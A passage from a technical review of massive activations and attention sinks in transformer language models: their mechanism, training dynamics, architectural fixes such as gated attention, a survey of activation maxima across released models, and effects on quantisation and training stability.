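$$\mathcal{F}(\tilde{\mathbf{h}}) = W_{\text{down}}\big(\mathrm{SiLU}(W_{\text{gate}}\tilde{\mathbf{h}})\odot W_{\text{up}}\tilde{\mathbf{h}}\big),$$

where $\odot$ multiplies entry by entry. The function $\mathrm{SiLU}(x)=x/(1+e^{-x})$ is close to $x$ for large positive inputs and close to 0 for large negative ones. In Llama 2 7B, Sun and colleagues found that it leaves the spike tokens' values almost unchanged. Without it, each output channel $k$ is a sum of products of two linear functions of $\tilde{\mathbf{h}}$, which is a quadratic form:

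$$\mathcal{F}_k \approx \sum_i W_{\text{down}}^{(k,i)}\,(\mathbf{w}_{\text{gate},i}\cdot\tilde{\mathbf{h}})(\mathbf{w}_{\text{up},i}\cdot\tilde{\mathbf{h}}) = \tilde{\mathbf{h}}^\top S_k\,\tilde{\mathbf{h}}.$$

The symmetric matrix $S_k$ depends only on the weights. In a spike channel, one of its eigenvalues, $\lambda$, is far larger than the rest. If $\mathbf{s}$ is the matching eigenvector, with length 1, the output is about $\lambda(\mathbf{s}\cdot\tilde{\mathbf{h}})^2$. Normalisation has given $\tilde{\mathbf{h}}$ a length of $\sqrt{d}$, so $\mathbf{s}\cdot\tilde{\mathbf{h}}=\sqrt{d}\cos\theta$, where $\theta$ is the angle between the token and $\mathbf{s}$. Therefore

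$$\mathcal{F}_k \approx \lambda\, d\cos^2\theta.$$

A token's output in a spike channel is about $\lambda d\cos^2\theta$, where $d$ is the number of channels and $\theta$ is the angle between the token and the direction $\mathbf{s}$. Sun and colleagues print the last line of their derivation as $\lambda\sqrt{d}\cos\theta$, which does not follow from the line before it. With 4,096 channels, $\cos^2\theta$ averages 1/4,096 for a token pointing in a random direction, so its output is about $\lambda$. The output is 2,048 times as large for a token at 45 degrees to $\mathbf{s}$ and 4,096 times as large for a perfectly aligned one. The spike channels of a model share nearly the same $\mathbf{s}$, which is why they spike together and in fixed proportions.

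The first token lines up with $\mathbf{s}$ because of its position. It can attend only to itself, so an attention block applies the same linear map to it in every text, and training has shaped that map to turn almost any token towards $\mathbf{s}$, the spike direction. Sun and colleagues tried every item in the vocabulary as the first token. In all seven models they tested, at least 98.4% of items became spike tokens there, and the exceptions were mostly rare characters whose vectors had hardly changed during training. The same items rarely became spike tokens later in a text. Full stops and line breaks become spike tokens in a similar way. Their vectors are unusually large after the early normalisation steps, which makes some heads attend from them mainly to themselves, much as the first token must.

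### From spike to sink

After normalisation, the next attention block receives nearly the same vector for any token with the spike, whatever the text, and attention can use that consistency. Take a token with 4,096 channels, one holding 1,000 and the rest holding values near 1. Its length is $\sqrt{1{,}000^2+4{,}095}$, or about 1,002. RMSNorm multiplies every entry by 64/1,002, which leaves about 64 in the spike channel and about 0.06 everywhere else. Two such tokens with nothing in common in their other 4,095 channels would still have a cosine similarity of about 0.996.

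Each head computes its keys from these vectors, so the keys of spike tokens are nearly constant too. Sun and colleagues found that these keys usually occupy only one or two dimensions. In some heads, the queries of ordinary tokens lie closer to this nearly constant key than to the keys of other ordinary tokens, so these heads send most of their attention to the spike token and become sink heads. In the remaining heads, the queries are not closer to the spike token's key, and attention depends on the content of the text.

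Beyond a certain size, a bigger spike barely changes the input to attention. Raising the value in the example from 1,000 to 10,000 moves the normalised entry only from 63.9 to 64.0. The maximum activation can therefore differ tenfold between two models whose attention blocks receive almost the same input.

### One layer, or one channel

Two other studies from 2026 locate the onset more narrowly. *A Single Layer to Explain Them All* (Shi, Wang and colleagues, 2026) attributes it to a single layer in each model. In Qwen3-4B this is layer 7, where the normalisation step before the feed-forward block enlarges the first token more than the others, and the feed-forward block then amplifies it greatly. Sun and colleagues list one or two blocks per model, including two in neighbouring layers for Qwen2.5 7B. They also don't give normalisation a separate role in creating the spike. This difference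 is mostly in how the computation is described, since they fold normalisation's learned scales into the next weight matrix, which produces the same output.

Mao, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Massive Activation Gating Channel in Large Language Models*, trace the onset of massive activations to one channel of the feed-forward block's input. In LLaMA-3.2-1B it is channel 894 of 2,048. In one five-token example, the first token had a value of 8.8 in that channel and less than 2 in every other channel. The other four tokens had values between about −0.8 and 1.0 in channel 894. Mao and colleagues also fed the block random vectors. Massive activations appeared in the output when they moved a vector's largest entry into channel 894, but not when they moved it into channel 0 or 1,742. They identified such a channel in six models with 1 to 32 billion parameters, at a different position in each.

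They also dispute the assumption that SiLU leaves spike tokens unchanged. The cosine similarity between its input and output was 0.97 in LLaMA-2-7B but only 0.23 in Qwen2.5-1.5B and 0.30 in QwQ-32B. Their own derivation doesn't need this assumption. As the value $x$ in the gating channel grows, SiLU passes the hidden units whose gate input is positive and shuts off those whose gate input is negative, so the output approaches $x^2$ times a fixed mixture of columns of $W_{\text{down}}$. In LLaMA-3.2-1B, a single column out of 8,192 dominates the mixture, and that column already has the shape of a massive activation. In both accounts the block amplifies quadratically, but the hidden units that contribute are different. Sun and colleagues derived their version for Llama 2 7B and noted that other models differ in detail.

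A further experiment by Mao and colleagues fits less well with the claim that one channel controls the spike. They overwrote channel 894 of the first token in ten sentences and measured how much attention the token received in the next layer. With the channel at its natural value of 8.8, the share was 0.89. Setting the channel to −7.5 or lower reduced the share to about 0.46 and eliminated the massive activations. But the share stayed near 0.89 at every setting down to −2.5, a range that includes the near-zero values typical of ordinary tokens. Either the spike survives without a large value in this channel or the sink survives without the spike. In both cases, something besides channel 894 distinguishes the first token from the others.

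### Why training produces them

None of this explains why a model would learn to make such large values. Because normalisation hides a token's size from every block, size brings little direct benefit when the model processes text. Chen, Lin and Yao (2026), in *Attention Sinks Induce Gradient Sinks*, look for the benefit in the backward pass, the stage of training that computes gradients. In one head, the gradient for the value vector of token $s$ is

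$$\nabla_{\mathbf{v}_s}\mathcal{L}=\sum_{t\ge s}A_{t,s}\,\mathbf{g}_t,$$

where $\mathbf{g}_t$ is the gradient at the head's output for token $t$. A token that receives half the attention of 2,000 later tokens therefore also collects half of their gradients. In six models with up to 9 billion parameters, the gradient at the first token was typically 10 to 100 times the average over the next 31 tokens.

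A large activation counteracts this. RMSNorm multiplies any gradient passing back through it by at most $\gamma/\mathrm{rms}(\mathbf{x})$, where $\gamma$ is the largest learned scale and $\mathrm{rms}(\mathbf{x})=\lVert\mathbf{x}\rVert/\sqrt{d}$ is the token's root-mean-square size. The token in the earlier example, with one entry of 1,000, has a root-mean-square size of about 15.7, compared with about 1 for an ordinary token. The bound on the spike token's gradient is therefore about sixteen times tighter.

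On this view, the sink comes first, and the massive activation grows in response to the gradients the sink attracts. If so, damping those gradients in some other way should remove the spikes but leave the sinks. Chen and colleagues report this result both for V-scale, a change to how the model computes value vectors, and for a control that altered only the backward pass. Sun and colleagues describe the opposite order, in which the spike makes the sink possible. The two orders are compatible if the second describes a finished model, where the spike in one layer sets up the sinks in the next, and the first describes training, where gradients from the sinks may drive the spike's growth.

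McClendon, Gallego-Feliciano and Saravanos (2026), in *The Life Cycle of a Massive Activation*, tested part of this in a 51-million-parameter model. They removed the sink token's large channels one at a time and measured the token's gradient. The gradient multiplied by the token's root-mean-square size stayed nearly constant, between 0.89 and 0.95, as the bound suggests. Removing the largest channel changed the token's size by only about 5%. In that model, then, the damping depends on the whole vector, and the largest channel is only one of several contributors. This may not hold in models trained for longer, where a few channels are far larger than the rest.

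Weight decay, which shrinks every weight slightly at each training step, limits the growth of activations. McClendon and colleagues continued training from a checkpoint near the peak. The median activation kept rising without weight decay, but with it fell by 11% at a constant learning rate and by 18% when the learning rate declined on schedule. The largest activation's peak scaled roughly with one over the square root of the decay coefficient, so a quarter of the decay would give about twice the peak.

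This life cycle complicates monitoring. In a healthy run, the max-to-median ratio can keep rising while the maximum declines, because the median can fall faster. A list of suspect channels also does not carry over from one run to the next. Three copies of Pythia-410m that differed only in their random seed had no channel in common among their top three. Within the standard run, however, the eventual top three were in place by about step 4,000 of 143,000, so a monitor could follow them from then on.

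### Removing spikes and sinks

Sun and colleagues trained 7-billion-parameter models from scratch, most of them on 100 billion tokens, changing one setting at a time to find out which design choices matter. They counted a head as a sink head if some token in the first half of a text received more than 0.3 of the head's attention on average.

| Change to the model | Perplexity | Sink heads | Largest activation |
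|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10.1 | 46.0% | 3,818 |
| Also normalise each block's output | 9.8 | 44.7% | 520 |
| Same, with input normalisation only on queries and keys | 10.0 | 42.0% | 92 |
| Replace normalisation with DynamicTanh | 10.0 | 61.0% | 153 |
| Gate each head, depending on the current token | 10.1 | 6.4% | 186 |
| Gate each head by a fixed amount | 10.1 | 41.3% | 1,884 |
| No weight decay | 10.4 | 33.8% | 12,275 |
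| Compute the loss only from token 1,024 onwards | 10.1 | 13.0% | 38,470 |

Sandwich normalisation normalises a block's output before adding it to the residual stream, which stops any one block from adding a huge value. DynamicTanh squashes each channel separately, so a large channel cannot shrink the others. Both changes cut the largest activation by a factor of at least seven without raising perplexity, but many sinks remained, so sinks can form without spikes. Conversely, the model in the last row has ten times the usual maximum activation but far fewer sinks, with the same perplexity as the baseline.

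A gate that depends on the current token removes both. It multiplies the output of an attention head by numbers between 0 and 1, which the model computes from the token doing the attending:

$$Y' = Y\odot\sigma(XW_\theta).$$

Here $Y$ is the head's output, $X$ holds the normalised token vectors, $W_\theta$ is a learned matrix and $\sigma$ is the sigmoid function. When the gate is close to zero, the head contributes almost nothing, whichever tokens it attends to.

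In *Gated Attention for Large Language Models*, Qiu, Wang and colleagues (2025) compared many versions of the gate in models with 15 billion parameters, of which about 2.5 billion are active for any token. They trained each model on 400 billion tokens. The activation figures here are the maximum in each layer, averaged over layers.

| Gate | Attention to first token | Mean maximum activation | Perplexity |
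|---|---|---|---|
| None | 46.7% | 1,053 | 6.026 |
| Separate for each head and channel | 4.8% | 94 | 5.761 |
| Shared across heads | 30.1% | 286 | 5.801 |
| On the value vectors | 29.7% | 125 | 5.820 |
| Same for every input | 36.4% | 471 | 5.917 |
| Separate, but never below 0.5 | 45.1% | 892 | 5.900 |

In Qiu and colleagues' results, the shared gate and the value gate reduced attention to the first token from 46.7% to about 30%, although the paper says they do not reduce it. The value gate cut the mean maximum activation by 88% but attention to the first token by only 36%, so massive activations can largely disappear while much of the attention sink remains.

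Every gate improved perplexity, but removing sinks and spikes does not explain all of the gain. The gate whose values could not fall below 0.5 left both almost intact and still achieved nearly half of the best gate's improvement. Qiu and colleagues attribute this part of the gain to the nonlinearity that the gate adds between two linear steps. The additional parameters explain little of it, since using the same number for more attention heads only lowered perplexity to 5.953.

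The gate also made training more stable. In a 48-layer model with 1.7 billion parameters, trained on a trillion tokens, raising the maximum learning rate from 0.0053 to 0.008 made the ungated version diverge. The gated version reached a slightly better perplexity at the higher rate (7.078) than at the lower one (7.101). In a shorter run of the same architecture, sandwich normalisation also stabilised an ungated model at the higher rate, reducing its perplexity from 9.195 to 7.407. Sandwich normalisation reduces spikes but keeps sinks, so this result suggests that spikes threatened stability more than sinks did. The evidence is weak because sandwich normalisation limits every block's output, not just the spikes. Qiu and colleagues suggest that smaller activations cause fewer rounding errors in 16-bit arithmetic, but they did not isolate that effect.

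*Abstention and Noise Filtering* (Wang, 2026) compares models of 10 to 350 million parameters that differ only in their attention design. One variant adds to each head an imaginary token with a value of zero, so the head can attend to nothing. This lowered the loss by 0.0185 in the smallest model and by 0.0052, or about half a percent of perplexity, at 124 million parameters. At 350 million, the estimated reduction was 0.0103, with a standard error almost as large. Mechanisms controlled by the query removed the attention sink, but gates that depended only on the value vector did not.

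Rizwan and colleagues could not reproduce the effect of gating in models of about a million parameters. Average attention to the first token fell from 31.6% without gating to 26.1% with it, but the three ungated runs, which differed only in their seed, had shares of 45.5%, 8.9% and 40.5%. The gates also stayed mostly open, with an average value of 0.69 after 1,500 steps, compared with 0.12 in the large models of Qiu and colleagues. The experiment therefore provides little evidence about gating, but it does give a reason for caution in using sinks as a statistic, because the seed alone can change a sink's size fivefold, at least in small models.

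Gating also changes the normal spread of directions in attention outputs. In *Attention Sinks as Spectral Spikes*, Kim, Shin and Park (2026) measured these outputs in a gated one-billion-parameter model just before and just after the gate. The gate raised their effective rank, mainly by weakening the directions that lined up with sinks. If a gated model has a higher effective rank than an ungated one, the gate alone may therefore explain the difference. This matters for released models, since Qwen3-Next already uses a gate.

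### Do sinks and spikes do useful work?

There is good evidence that attention sinks serve a function. Attention weights must sum to 1, so a head has to attend to something even when no token is relevant. Attending to a sink token with a small value vector adds almost nothing to the residual stream, which researchers call a no-op.

*Attention Sinks Are Provably Necessary in Softmax Transformers* (2026) proves the argument for one task. The model must output the average of the earlier tokens when it meets a trigger token and output zero everywhere else. Any single-layer softmax model whose error on this task approaches zero must put nearly all its attention on one fixed token wherever there is no trigger. In a deeper model, at least one layer must form a sink at some non-trigger position. Replacing softmax with ReLU attention, whose weights need not sum to 1, removed the sink and kept the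 accuracy. The task is deliberately simple, but the results identify the requirement that attention weights sum to 1 as the cause of the sink.

Rizwan and colleagues found a similar pattern by changing the training task instead of the attention function. Their ungated model put 31.6% of its attention on the first token when it had to predict every token, and 4.9% when only the final answer counted towards the loss. The model answered about equally well either way. A model apparently has less need for a sink when it has fewer occasions to output something irrelevant.

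Sinks may also limit the token mixing that leads to rank collapse. Barbero and colleagues argued in 2025 that attending to the first token keeps representations from blending too much with depth. Súkeník and Lampert (2026), in *Sink vs. diagonal patterns as mechanisms for attention switch and oversmoothing prevention*, qualify this by specifying the conditions under which spread-out attention mixes tokens more than concentrated attention does. They find that real models often meet these conditions. They also prove that a sink is equivalent to a switch that sets the attention output to exactly zero. A head could also avoid mixing by making each token attend to itself, but their comparison of what the two patterns require explains why pretrained models tend to use sinks.

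If attention sinks are useful to a model, their presence doesn't indicate a fault, though their absence might. Sun and colleagues propose the share of sink heads as a sign of healthy optimisation. In their experiments, the share was 18.6% (perplexity 11.8) at a learning rate that was far too low and 51.5% (perplexity 10.0) at the best learning rate. A poorly chosen optimiser setting cut it to 20.9%. But they also found that keeping the learning rate high to the end of training raised the share to 56.8% while perplexity worsened from 10.1 to 10.7. A model with a working gate is also sound despite having almost no sinks. The share of sink heads could at best be used to compare runs of one design, where held-out loss already shows most of the difference.

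The evidence that massive activations serve a function is weaker. *Massive Activations Are Architecturally Robust* (2026) describes models of 160 and 290 million parameters with a separate, protected part of the residual stream reserved for the answer. Training recreated massive activations inside that part, and pressure to keep it sparse made them larger. The paper interprets this as evidence for a function. The result shows that training strongly favours massive activations in a standard transformer, but not that models need them, since the models with sandwich normalisation or DynamicTanh did as well with far smaller ones.

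### Are they an accident of design?

Sun and colleagues argue that spikes arise because most transformers normalise only the input of each block, which lets large values build up in the residual stream, and that the model then uses those values to form sinks. Either phenomenon can disappear without harming perplexity, so they regard the frequent overlap between the two as incidental.

The evidence supports their claim about spikes, but their own experiments suggest that sinks meet a need created by softmax attention that gates can also meet. Token-dependent gates removed the sinks, whereas fixed gates, which cannot switch a head off for some tokens and on for others, did not.

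On this reading, an extreme activation mostly reflects a model's design and training settings. The largest activation in the experiments ranged from 92 to 42,365 among models whose perplexities differed by about 1%. Doubling the training data halved the maximum and improved perplexity from 10.1 to 9.5, while removing weight decay tripled the maximum and made perplexity slightly worse. A high maximum is informative only when compared with models that have the same normalisation, gates, weight decay and training length. Even then, it may reflect a changed setting rather than damage.

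### Do they cause harm?

The clearest harm from massive activations is lost numerical precision. An 8-bit integer format has 127 steps on each side of zero. If one scale covers a whole vector and its largest entry is 1,000, each step is about 7.9 wide, and ordinary values near 1 round to zero. If the largest entry is 94, each step is about 0.74 wide, and a value of 1 rounds to 0.74. *Attention Sink in Transformers* lists problems with low-precision deployment and training stability among the main reasons researchers now try to remove sinks and the extreme values that accompany them.

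Shi and colleagues describe a different drawback. Once a massive activation has formed, the first token's vector has almost the same direction for every input, which they argue makes attention less responsive to the text. They weakened this direction by masking some of the channels with the largest normalisation scales. This raised a fine-tuned Qwen3-4B's scores on five benchmarks by 0.1 to 0.9 points without further training. These small gains suggest that the fixed direction does little harm, and Shi and colleagues recommend weakening sinks instead of eliminating them.

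Long texts may be an exception. Qiu and colleagues trained gated and ungated models to handle 32,000 tokens. At that length, the gated model scored 79.8 on RULER, a test of long-context skills, and the ungated one scored 79.5. After a standard adjustment extended both models to 128,000 tokens, the gated model scored 58.8 and the ungated one 31.7. Sinks seem to do little damage at the lengths a model has trained on, but they may cause problems when its position encoding is changed. The gate has other effects too, and Qiu and colleagues offer no firm explanation for the gap.

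An extreme activation is a reasonable warning for an engineer about to convert a model to 8-bit arithmetic or raise the learning rate of a long run, because in those cases the maximum activation directly measures a risk, whatever caused it. An extreme activation is not comparably strong evidence that a model running at its normal precision has learned less than it should have.

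## How much activations vary among released models

To call an activation abnormal, we need to know which activations are typical of sound models of the same kind. The broadest evidence is the survey by Chen and colleagues, who measured the largest activation in 27 open checkpoints from eight families.

### How the survey worked

Chen and colleagues ran the same 5,000 texts, about 19.5 million tokens, through every model. The corpus mixes mathematics and science, code, web pages, reference works, and text in Chinese and some less common languages. They cut each text to a set length, which was 4,096 tokens for 93% of the texts.

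For each model, the statistic $M=\max|a|$ is the largest absolute value across six kinds of recorded activation: the token embeddings, the residual stream after each layer, the attention block outputs, the feed-forward block outputs, the values that enter the feed-forward gates, and the final normalisation output. Of the 27 checkpoints, 24 form the main analysis and three are instruction-tuned versions of Qwen2.5 models. The maximum occurred in the residual stream in 22 of the 24, in a feed-forward output in GPT-OSS-20B, and in the final normalisation output in Qwen3.5-0.8B.

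Rescanning four models on random subsamples changed the maxima little. The largest coefficient of variation (the standard deviation divided by the mean) was 10.1% with 1,000 texts and 8.2% with 2,000. This stability is unsurprising if the first token produces a spike in almost any text. In Gemma3-27B-it, for instance, the ten largest values are all 696,320. Rounding contributes to these ties, because the published peaks are all values that can be represented exactly in bfloat16, a 16-bit number format whose steps are 4,096 wide at that size. The subsamples came from the same corpus, so the check did not cover longer texts, although several models accept 32,000 tokens or more.

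### The range of maxima

The lowest maximum was 122, in Qwen3.5-0.8B, and the highest was 696,320, in Gemma3-27B-it. Size explains only a small part of this range. Within most families, the maximum grows with the number of parameters. In Qwen2.5, it is 7,968 at 1.5 billion parameters, 13,248 at 7 billion and 30,848 at 32 billion. But in Gemma 2, the 9-billion-parameter model has a lower maximum than the 2-billion one.

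Differences between generations can be much larger. Among Qwen models of about 30 billion parameters, the maximum rose slightly from 30,848 in Qwen2.5 to 35,328 in Qwen3, then fell to about 1,850 in Qwen3.5. Attention gates like those in Qwen3-Next would have such an effect, but Chen and colleagues did not test for it or establish the cause of the fall. Gemma 3 models have higher maximums than Gemma 2 models, but this comparison is less controlled because the Gemma 3 checkpoints are instruction-tuned and the Gemma 2 ones are not.

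Mixture-of-experts models split each feed-forward block into many smaller networks, called experts, and send each token through only a few of them. Two of these models have much smaller maximum activations than conventional (dense) models from the same developer. Qwen3-30B-A3B peaks at 1,512, which is 23.4 times lower than Qwen3-32B, and Qwen3.5-35B-A3B peaks at 132, which is 14.0 times lower than Qwen3.5-27B. These are only two pairs, and the models in each pair may also differ in training. The design doesn't guarantee small activations, since GPT-OSS-20B is also a mixture of experts and its maximum is at least 43,008, higher than that of the dense Qwen3-32B.

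A model with a lower peak activation may still depend on the mechanism that produces it. *Attention Sink in Transformers* describes an experiment on Qwen3-30B-A3B in which removing three of the model's 6,144 experts caused catastrophic damage. These three experts generate the extreme values that produce the model's attention sinks.

### Which models have massive activations

A model meets the usual criterion if, in any layer, some entry in the residual stream exceeds 100 and is more than 1,000 times the median of its token's vector. The table covers about half of the main checkpoints, with ratios rounded to two significant figures. For models that meet the criterion, the values come from a single layer chosen to illustrate it, so they can be lower than the model's maximum across all layers.

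| Model | Largest activation | Median in the same token | Ratio | Counted as passing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 7,968 | 13.9 | 570 | No |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 13,248 | 5.00 | 2,600 | Yes |
| Qwen3-32B | 35,328 | 12.4 | 2,800 | Yes |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 1,512 | 0.578 | 2,600 | Yes |
| Qwen3.5-0.8B | 122 | 2.20 | 55 | No |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 956 | 3.42 | 280 | No |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 167 | 0.225 | 740 | Yes |
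| Qwen3.5-35B-A3B | 132 | 0.719 | 180 | No |
| Gemma2-2B | 2,992 | 50.5 | 59 | Yes |
| Gemma2-27B | 157,696 | 122 | 1,300 | Yes |
| Gemma3-27B-it | 696,320 | 31.2 | 22,000 | Yes |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 43,008 | 5.94 | 7,200 | Yes |

Chen and colleagues count 20 of the 24 models as passing. Qwen2.5-1.5B fails despite its high peak because the other values in the same token are also large. Chen and colleagues attribute the other three failures to the generally small activations of Qwen3.5. But Qwen3.5-9B and Qwen3.5-35B-A3B both exceed 100 in the residual stream, so they too fail because of the ratio. Qwen3.5-0.8B may fail both parts of the test, since its peak of 122 occurs outside the residual stream.

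The count of 20 is doubtful because, on the published figures, Gemma2-2B and Qwen3.5-27B also fall short of the required ratio of 1,000. Either they pass at a token that the survey does not list, or the correct count is 18. Nothing suggests that the models that fail are less sound than those that pass. The criterion identifies a particular shape of activation, which a well-trained model may or may not have.

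### Tuning and training length

Instruction tuning, which turns a text predictor into an assistant, barely changed the maximum activation in two of the three Qwen2.5 models. It stayed at 7,968 in the smallest model and rose from 13,248 to 13,312, a single bfloat16 step, in the 7-billion-parameter model. In the largest, it fell from 30,848 to 22,144. Tuning mainly lowered peaks in late layers and left the high plateau in the middle layers almost unchanged, so a monitor that recorded only the middle layers would have missed nearly all of the effect. Adapting Qwen2.5 to process images lowered the maximum moderately, by a factor of 1.6 at 7 billion parameters and 1.4 at 32 billion.

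Across Ling-mini's released checkpoints, the maximum activation rose from 7,648 after 5 trillion training tokens to 9,024 after 10 trillion, 9,600 after 15 trillion and 10,240 after 20 trillion, an increase of 34%. In the smaller models of Sun and colleagues, by contrast, doubling the training data halved the maximum. More training can therefore raise or lower the maximum, probably depending on settings such as weight decay and the learning-rate schedule.

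The ratio of maximum to median activation can change far more than the maximum. Between 15 and 20 trillion training tokens, Ling-mini's maximum rose by 7%, while the median listed for the token with that maximum fell from 4.06 to 1.32. The ratio more than tripled, from about 2,400 to 7,800. Some of that jump may come from the survey's choice of layer, but an alarm set on the ratio would have gone off during ordinary training.

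### Attention sinks across families

*Attention Sink in Transformers* reviews more than 200 studies and finds attention sinks in almost every kind of transformer. They form on the markers that begin and separate passages in BERT, an older language model, and on patches of plain background in image models. In LLaMA and other widely used language models, the first token receives the largest share of attention in 98% of heads.

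Some recent models are designed to avoid strong sinks, so they have a low share of sink heads. GPT-OSS and MiMo-V2-Flash have a learned bias that absorbs unneeded attention, and the developers of LongCat-Flash penalised both sinks and massive activations during training. A learned bias doesn't necessarily keep activations small, as GPT-OSS-20B shows.

The normal share of sink heads depends heavily on how researchers count them. *Why do LLMs attend to the first token?* (2025) reports stronger sinks in larger Llama 3.1 models, and a share of 45.97% for the 8B model with a threshold of 0.8. Gu and colleagues used a threshold of 0.3 and found a share of 99% in the closely related LLaMA3-8B. The two teams also used different texts, so the threshold may not explain the whole gap.

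Sinks also differ in where they form. *On the Existence and Behavior of Secondary Attention Sinks* (2025) describes additional sinks that emerge in the middle layers, sometimes on tokens far into a text. Among the 11 model families checked, it reports these sinks only in Qwen2, Qwen2.5, Qwen3, QwQ and the mathematical versions of Qwen2 and Qwen2.5. A monitor calibrated on another developer's models might flag such a sink as a fault, although it is normal for Qwen.

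Even within one model, the layer where an attention sink forms can change with the prompt. Yang and Song (2026), in *Before Attention Sinks Form*, located the first layer in which at least half the heads gave the first token more than 0.3 of their attention. In Qwen3 this was layer 3 for 10 prompts and layer 7 for 40, while the largest activation rose abruptly at layer 6 for both groups. The sink therefore formed before this spike for the 10 prompts, which is consistent with Sun and colleagues' finding that sinks do not need spikes.

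Yang and Song also tested whether the spread of singular values in the residual stream changes before a sink forms. Adding measures of that spread to measures of current attention raised the average precision of their predictions of a sink in the next layer from 0.857 to 0.913, out of a maximum of 1. The strength of the effect varied between sets of prompts, and they do not regard the spread as a universal warning statistic.

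### Activation spectra

The spectrum of a set of activations is the ordered list of eigenvalues of their covariance matrix. Researchers often summarise it with a power law, $\lambda_k\propto k^{-\alpha}$, where a larger exponent $\alpha$ means that fewer directions hold most of the variance. Jha and Reagen (2025) calculated in *Spectral Scaling Laws in Language Models* that, with 2,048 dimensions and an exponent of 0.8, the leading direction holds 5% of the variance and the top tenth of directions holds 54%. At 1.2 the figures are 22% and 86%, and at 2.0 they are 61% and 99.7%.

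Jha and Reagen report exponents of about 1.1 to 1.3 for feed-forward activations in LLaMA-type models. *Logarithmic-time Schedules for Scaling Language Models with Momentum* (2026) reports 1.2 to 1.3 for its own transformers, varying between layers and over training. Liu, Paquette and Sous, in *Evolution of the Spectral Dimension of Transformer Activations*, found exponents below 1 that rose with depth and fine-tuning.

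*The Spectral Geometry of Thought* (Liu, 2026) makes the widest comparison, covering 11 models from five families, and reports exponents from 0.83 to 1.84. These exponents are for singular values. Eigenvalues are proportional to squared singular values, so the equivalent range for eigenvalues is roughly 1.7 to 3.7. Without this conversion, the studies would wrongly appear to largely agree.

The same table labels its columns as reasoning and factual recall, but the differences between them match the shifts that Liu reports elsewhere between a prompt and the model's response. If the columns are read that way, Qwen2.5-7B has an exponent of 1.51 on prompts and 0.83 on its own responses, while Pythia-1B moves in the opposite direction, from 1.35 to 1.84. The change of 0.68 within Qwen2.5-7B is larger than the range across all 11 models on prompts (1.13 to 1.69). A baseline for a spectrum therefore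 has to hold the text fixed as well as the model.

Models with the same loss can also have different spectra. In *Spectral Lens*, Liu, Paquette and Sous (2026) trained models of the same design with different batch sizes, tuning the learning rate for each, and found that their spectra differed systematically even at the same loss. In a separate check, runs that differed only in random seed were much closer to one another than to runs with other batch sizes. An unusual spectrum may therefore reflect an ordinary choice of batch size.

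The normal effective rank also changes with depth. *How Language Models Compress and Compare* (2026) examined 14 models from four families and found that in all of them effective rank fell to a minimum in the middle layers and then rose again. A low rank in the middle layers is therefore typical of sound models.

### What a baseline has to match

No fixed threshold on the maximum activation separates healthy models from pathological ones. A threshold of 10,000 would flag at least 11 of the 24 main checkpoints in the survey by Chen and colleagues. It would flag Ling-mini after 20 trillion training tokens but not after 15 trillion, although nothing suggests that the extra training damaged the model. A useful baseline has to come from a model of the same family and generation, at a similar size and training stage.

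A baseline should match a model's specialisation as well as its family. *A Hyperbolicity Atlas of Large Language Model Hidden States* (2026) compared models of similar size on a measure of how tree-like the distances between their internal vectors are, where 0 means an exact tree. The medians ranged from 0.429 in Llama-3-8B-Instruct to 0.633 in Qwen2.5-Math-7B, and differences between families were larger than the effect of size within a family. But the mathematical and coding versions of Qwen2.5-7B differed by 0.256 on programming problems.

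Such close matching leaves very few models to compare. The survey has only one checkpoint for most combinations of family, size and stage, so it cannot show how much two equally sound training runs of the same recipe would differ. The 10% variation in the resampling test comes only from the choice of texts. A threshold also has to allow for variation between training runs, which may be larger. For a fine-tuned model, the closest available match is usually the model it was fine-tuned from.

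### What a high maximum does predict

A high maximum activation predicts rounding error when engineers convert activations to 8-bit integers using one scale for a whole layer. For Qwen2.5-7B, each step is about 104 wide, so any activation below 52 rounds to zero. At the layer that Chen and colleagues list for this model, 99% of activations are smaller than 4.

They tested the effect in eight models, using 128 texts to set the scale and 256 to measure the error at the layer with the highest peak. The measure was the signal-to-quantisation-noise ratio,

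$$\mathrm{SQNR}=10\log_{10}\frac{\sum_i x_i^2}{\sum_i(x_i-\hat x_i)^2},$$

where $\hat x_i$ is the rounded value. Higher is better. Qwen3.5-0.8B scored 29.1 decibels, which means that the squared error was about 0.1% of the squared signal. Most models with medium or high peaks scored 10 to 14 decibels, an error of 4% to 10%. The maximum is not the only influence, though. Qwen3.5-35B-A3B peaks at 132, almost the same as Qwen3.5-0.8B, but scored substantially lower.

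Chen and colleagues also tried clipping, which sets the scale at the 99.9th percentile and reduces larger values to that level. Scores for most models with medium or high peaks then fell to between 0.2 and 0.4 decibels. These low scores mostly reflect what happens to the spikes. For example, suppose a vector has 1,000 entries of 1 and a single entry of 1,000. If the maximum sets the scale, all the ordinary entries round to zero, yet the SQNR is 30 decibels because the spike is preserved. Clipping at 1 preserves every ordinary entry but scores about 0.01 decibels. The experiment measured error inside one layer and did not test how much worse the converted models performed. More elaborate conversion methods, such as rotating the vectors to spread a spike over many channels, also weaken the link between the maximum and the error.

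Overflow is a more direct risk. The 16-bit format float16 can hold numbers up to 65,504, and activations in three of the surveyed models (Gemma2-27B, Gemma3-4B-it and Gemma3-27B-it) exceed that limit. These models need a format with a wider range, such as bfloat16. An engineer can tell this from the maximum activation alone, without knowing why the activations are large.

### The missing failures

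Developers rarely release models that failed in training, so a survey of released models contains few known failures. It can show how often a proposed flag would fire on models that seem sound. It can't show how many faulty models the flag would catch, or whether failed models have higher, lower or ordinary activation peaks.

Jha and Reagen trained a 250-million-parameter model that normalised the residual stream after each block. A survey of released models would probably never include it. With narrow feed-forward blocks its perplexity was 27.1, but widening them to 2.67 times the width of the residual stream raised it to 1,428. Within a few thousand training steps, one or two directions held almost all the variance of the feed-forward activations. Using this pattern to detect a fault would still require the right baseline, because Wang saw a similar concentration in the residual stream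 of Qwen3-0.6B, which is a sound model.

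## What large training runs recorded around loss spikes

Known failures are rare among released models but common in the records of their training. Some developers have published how often the loss spiked during a large run, how they responded and which internal quantities they monitored. But engineers intervene as soon as something goes wrong, so the records rarely show what would have happened otherwise.

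A single loss spike can undo thousands of steps of training. *K2-Horizon* (2026) documents six open language models that the K2 Team trained at Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence. At step 84,114 in the training of the largest, which has 375 billion parameters, the loss began to climb from about 0.9 to 5.4. It stayed above 2 for 151 steps. The team later resumed the run from step 82,001, discarding about 2,550 steps, or 85 billion tokens, of training.

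### Skipping, rolling back and restarting

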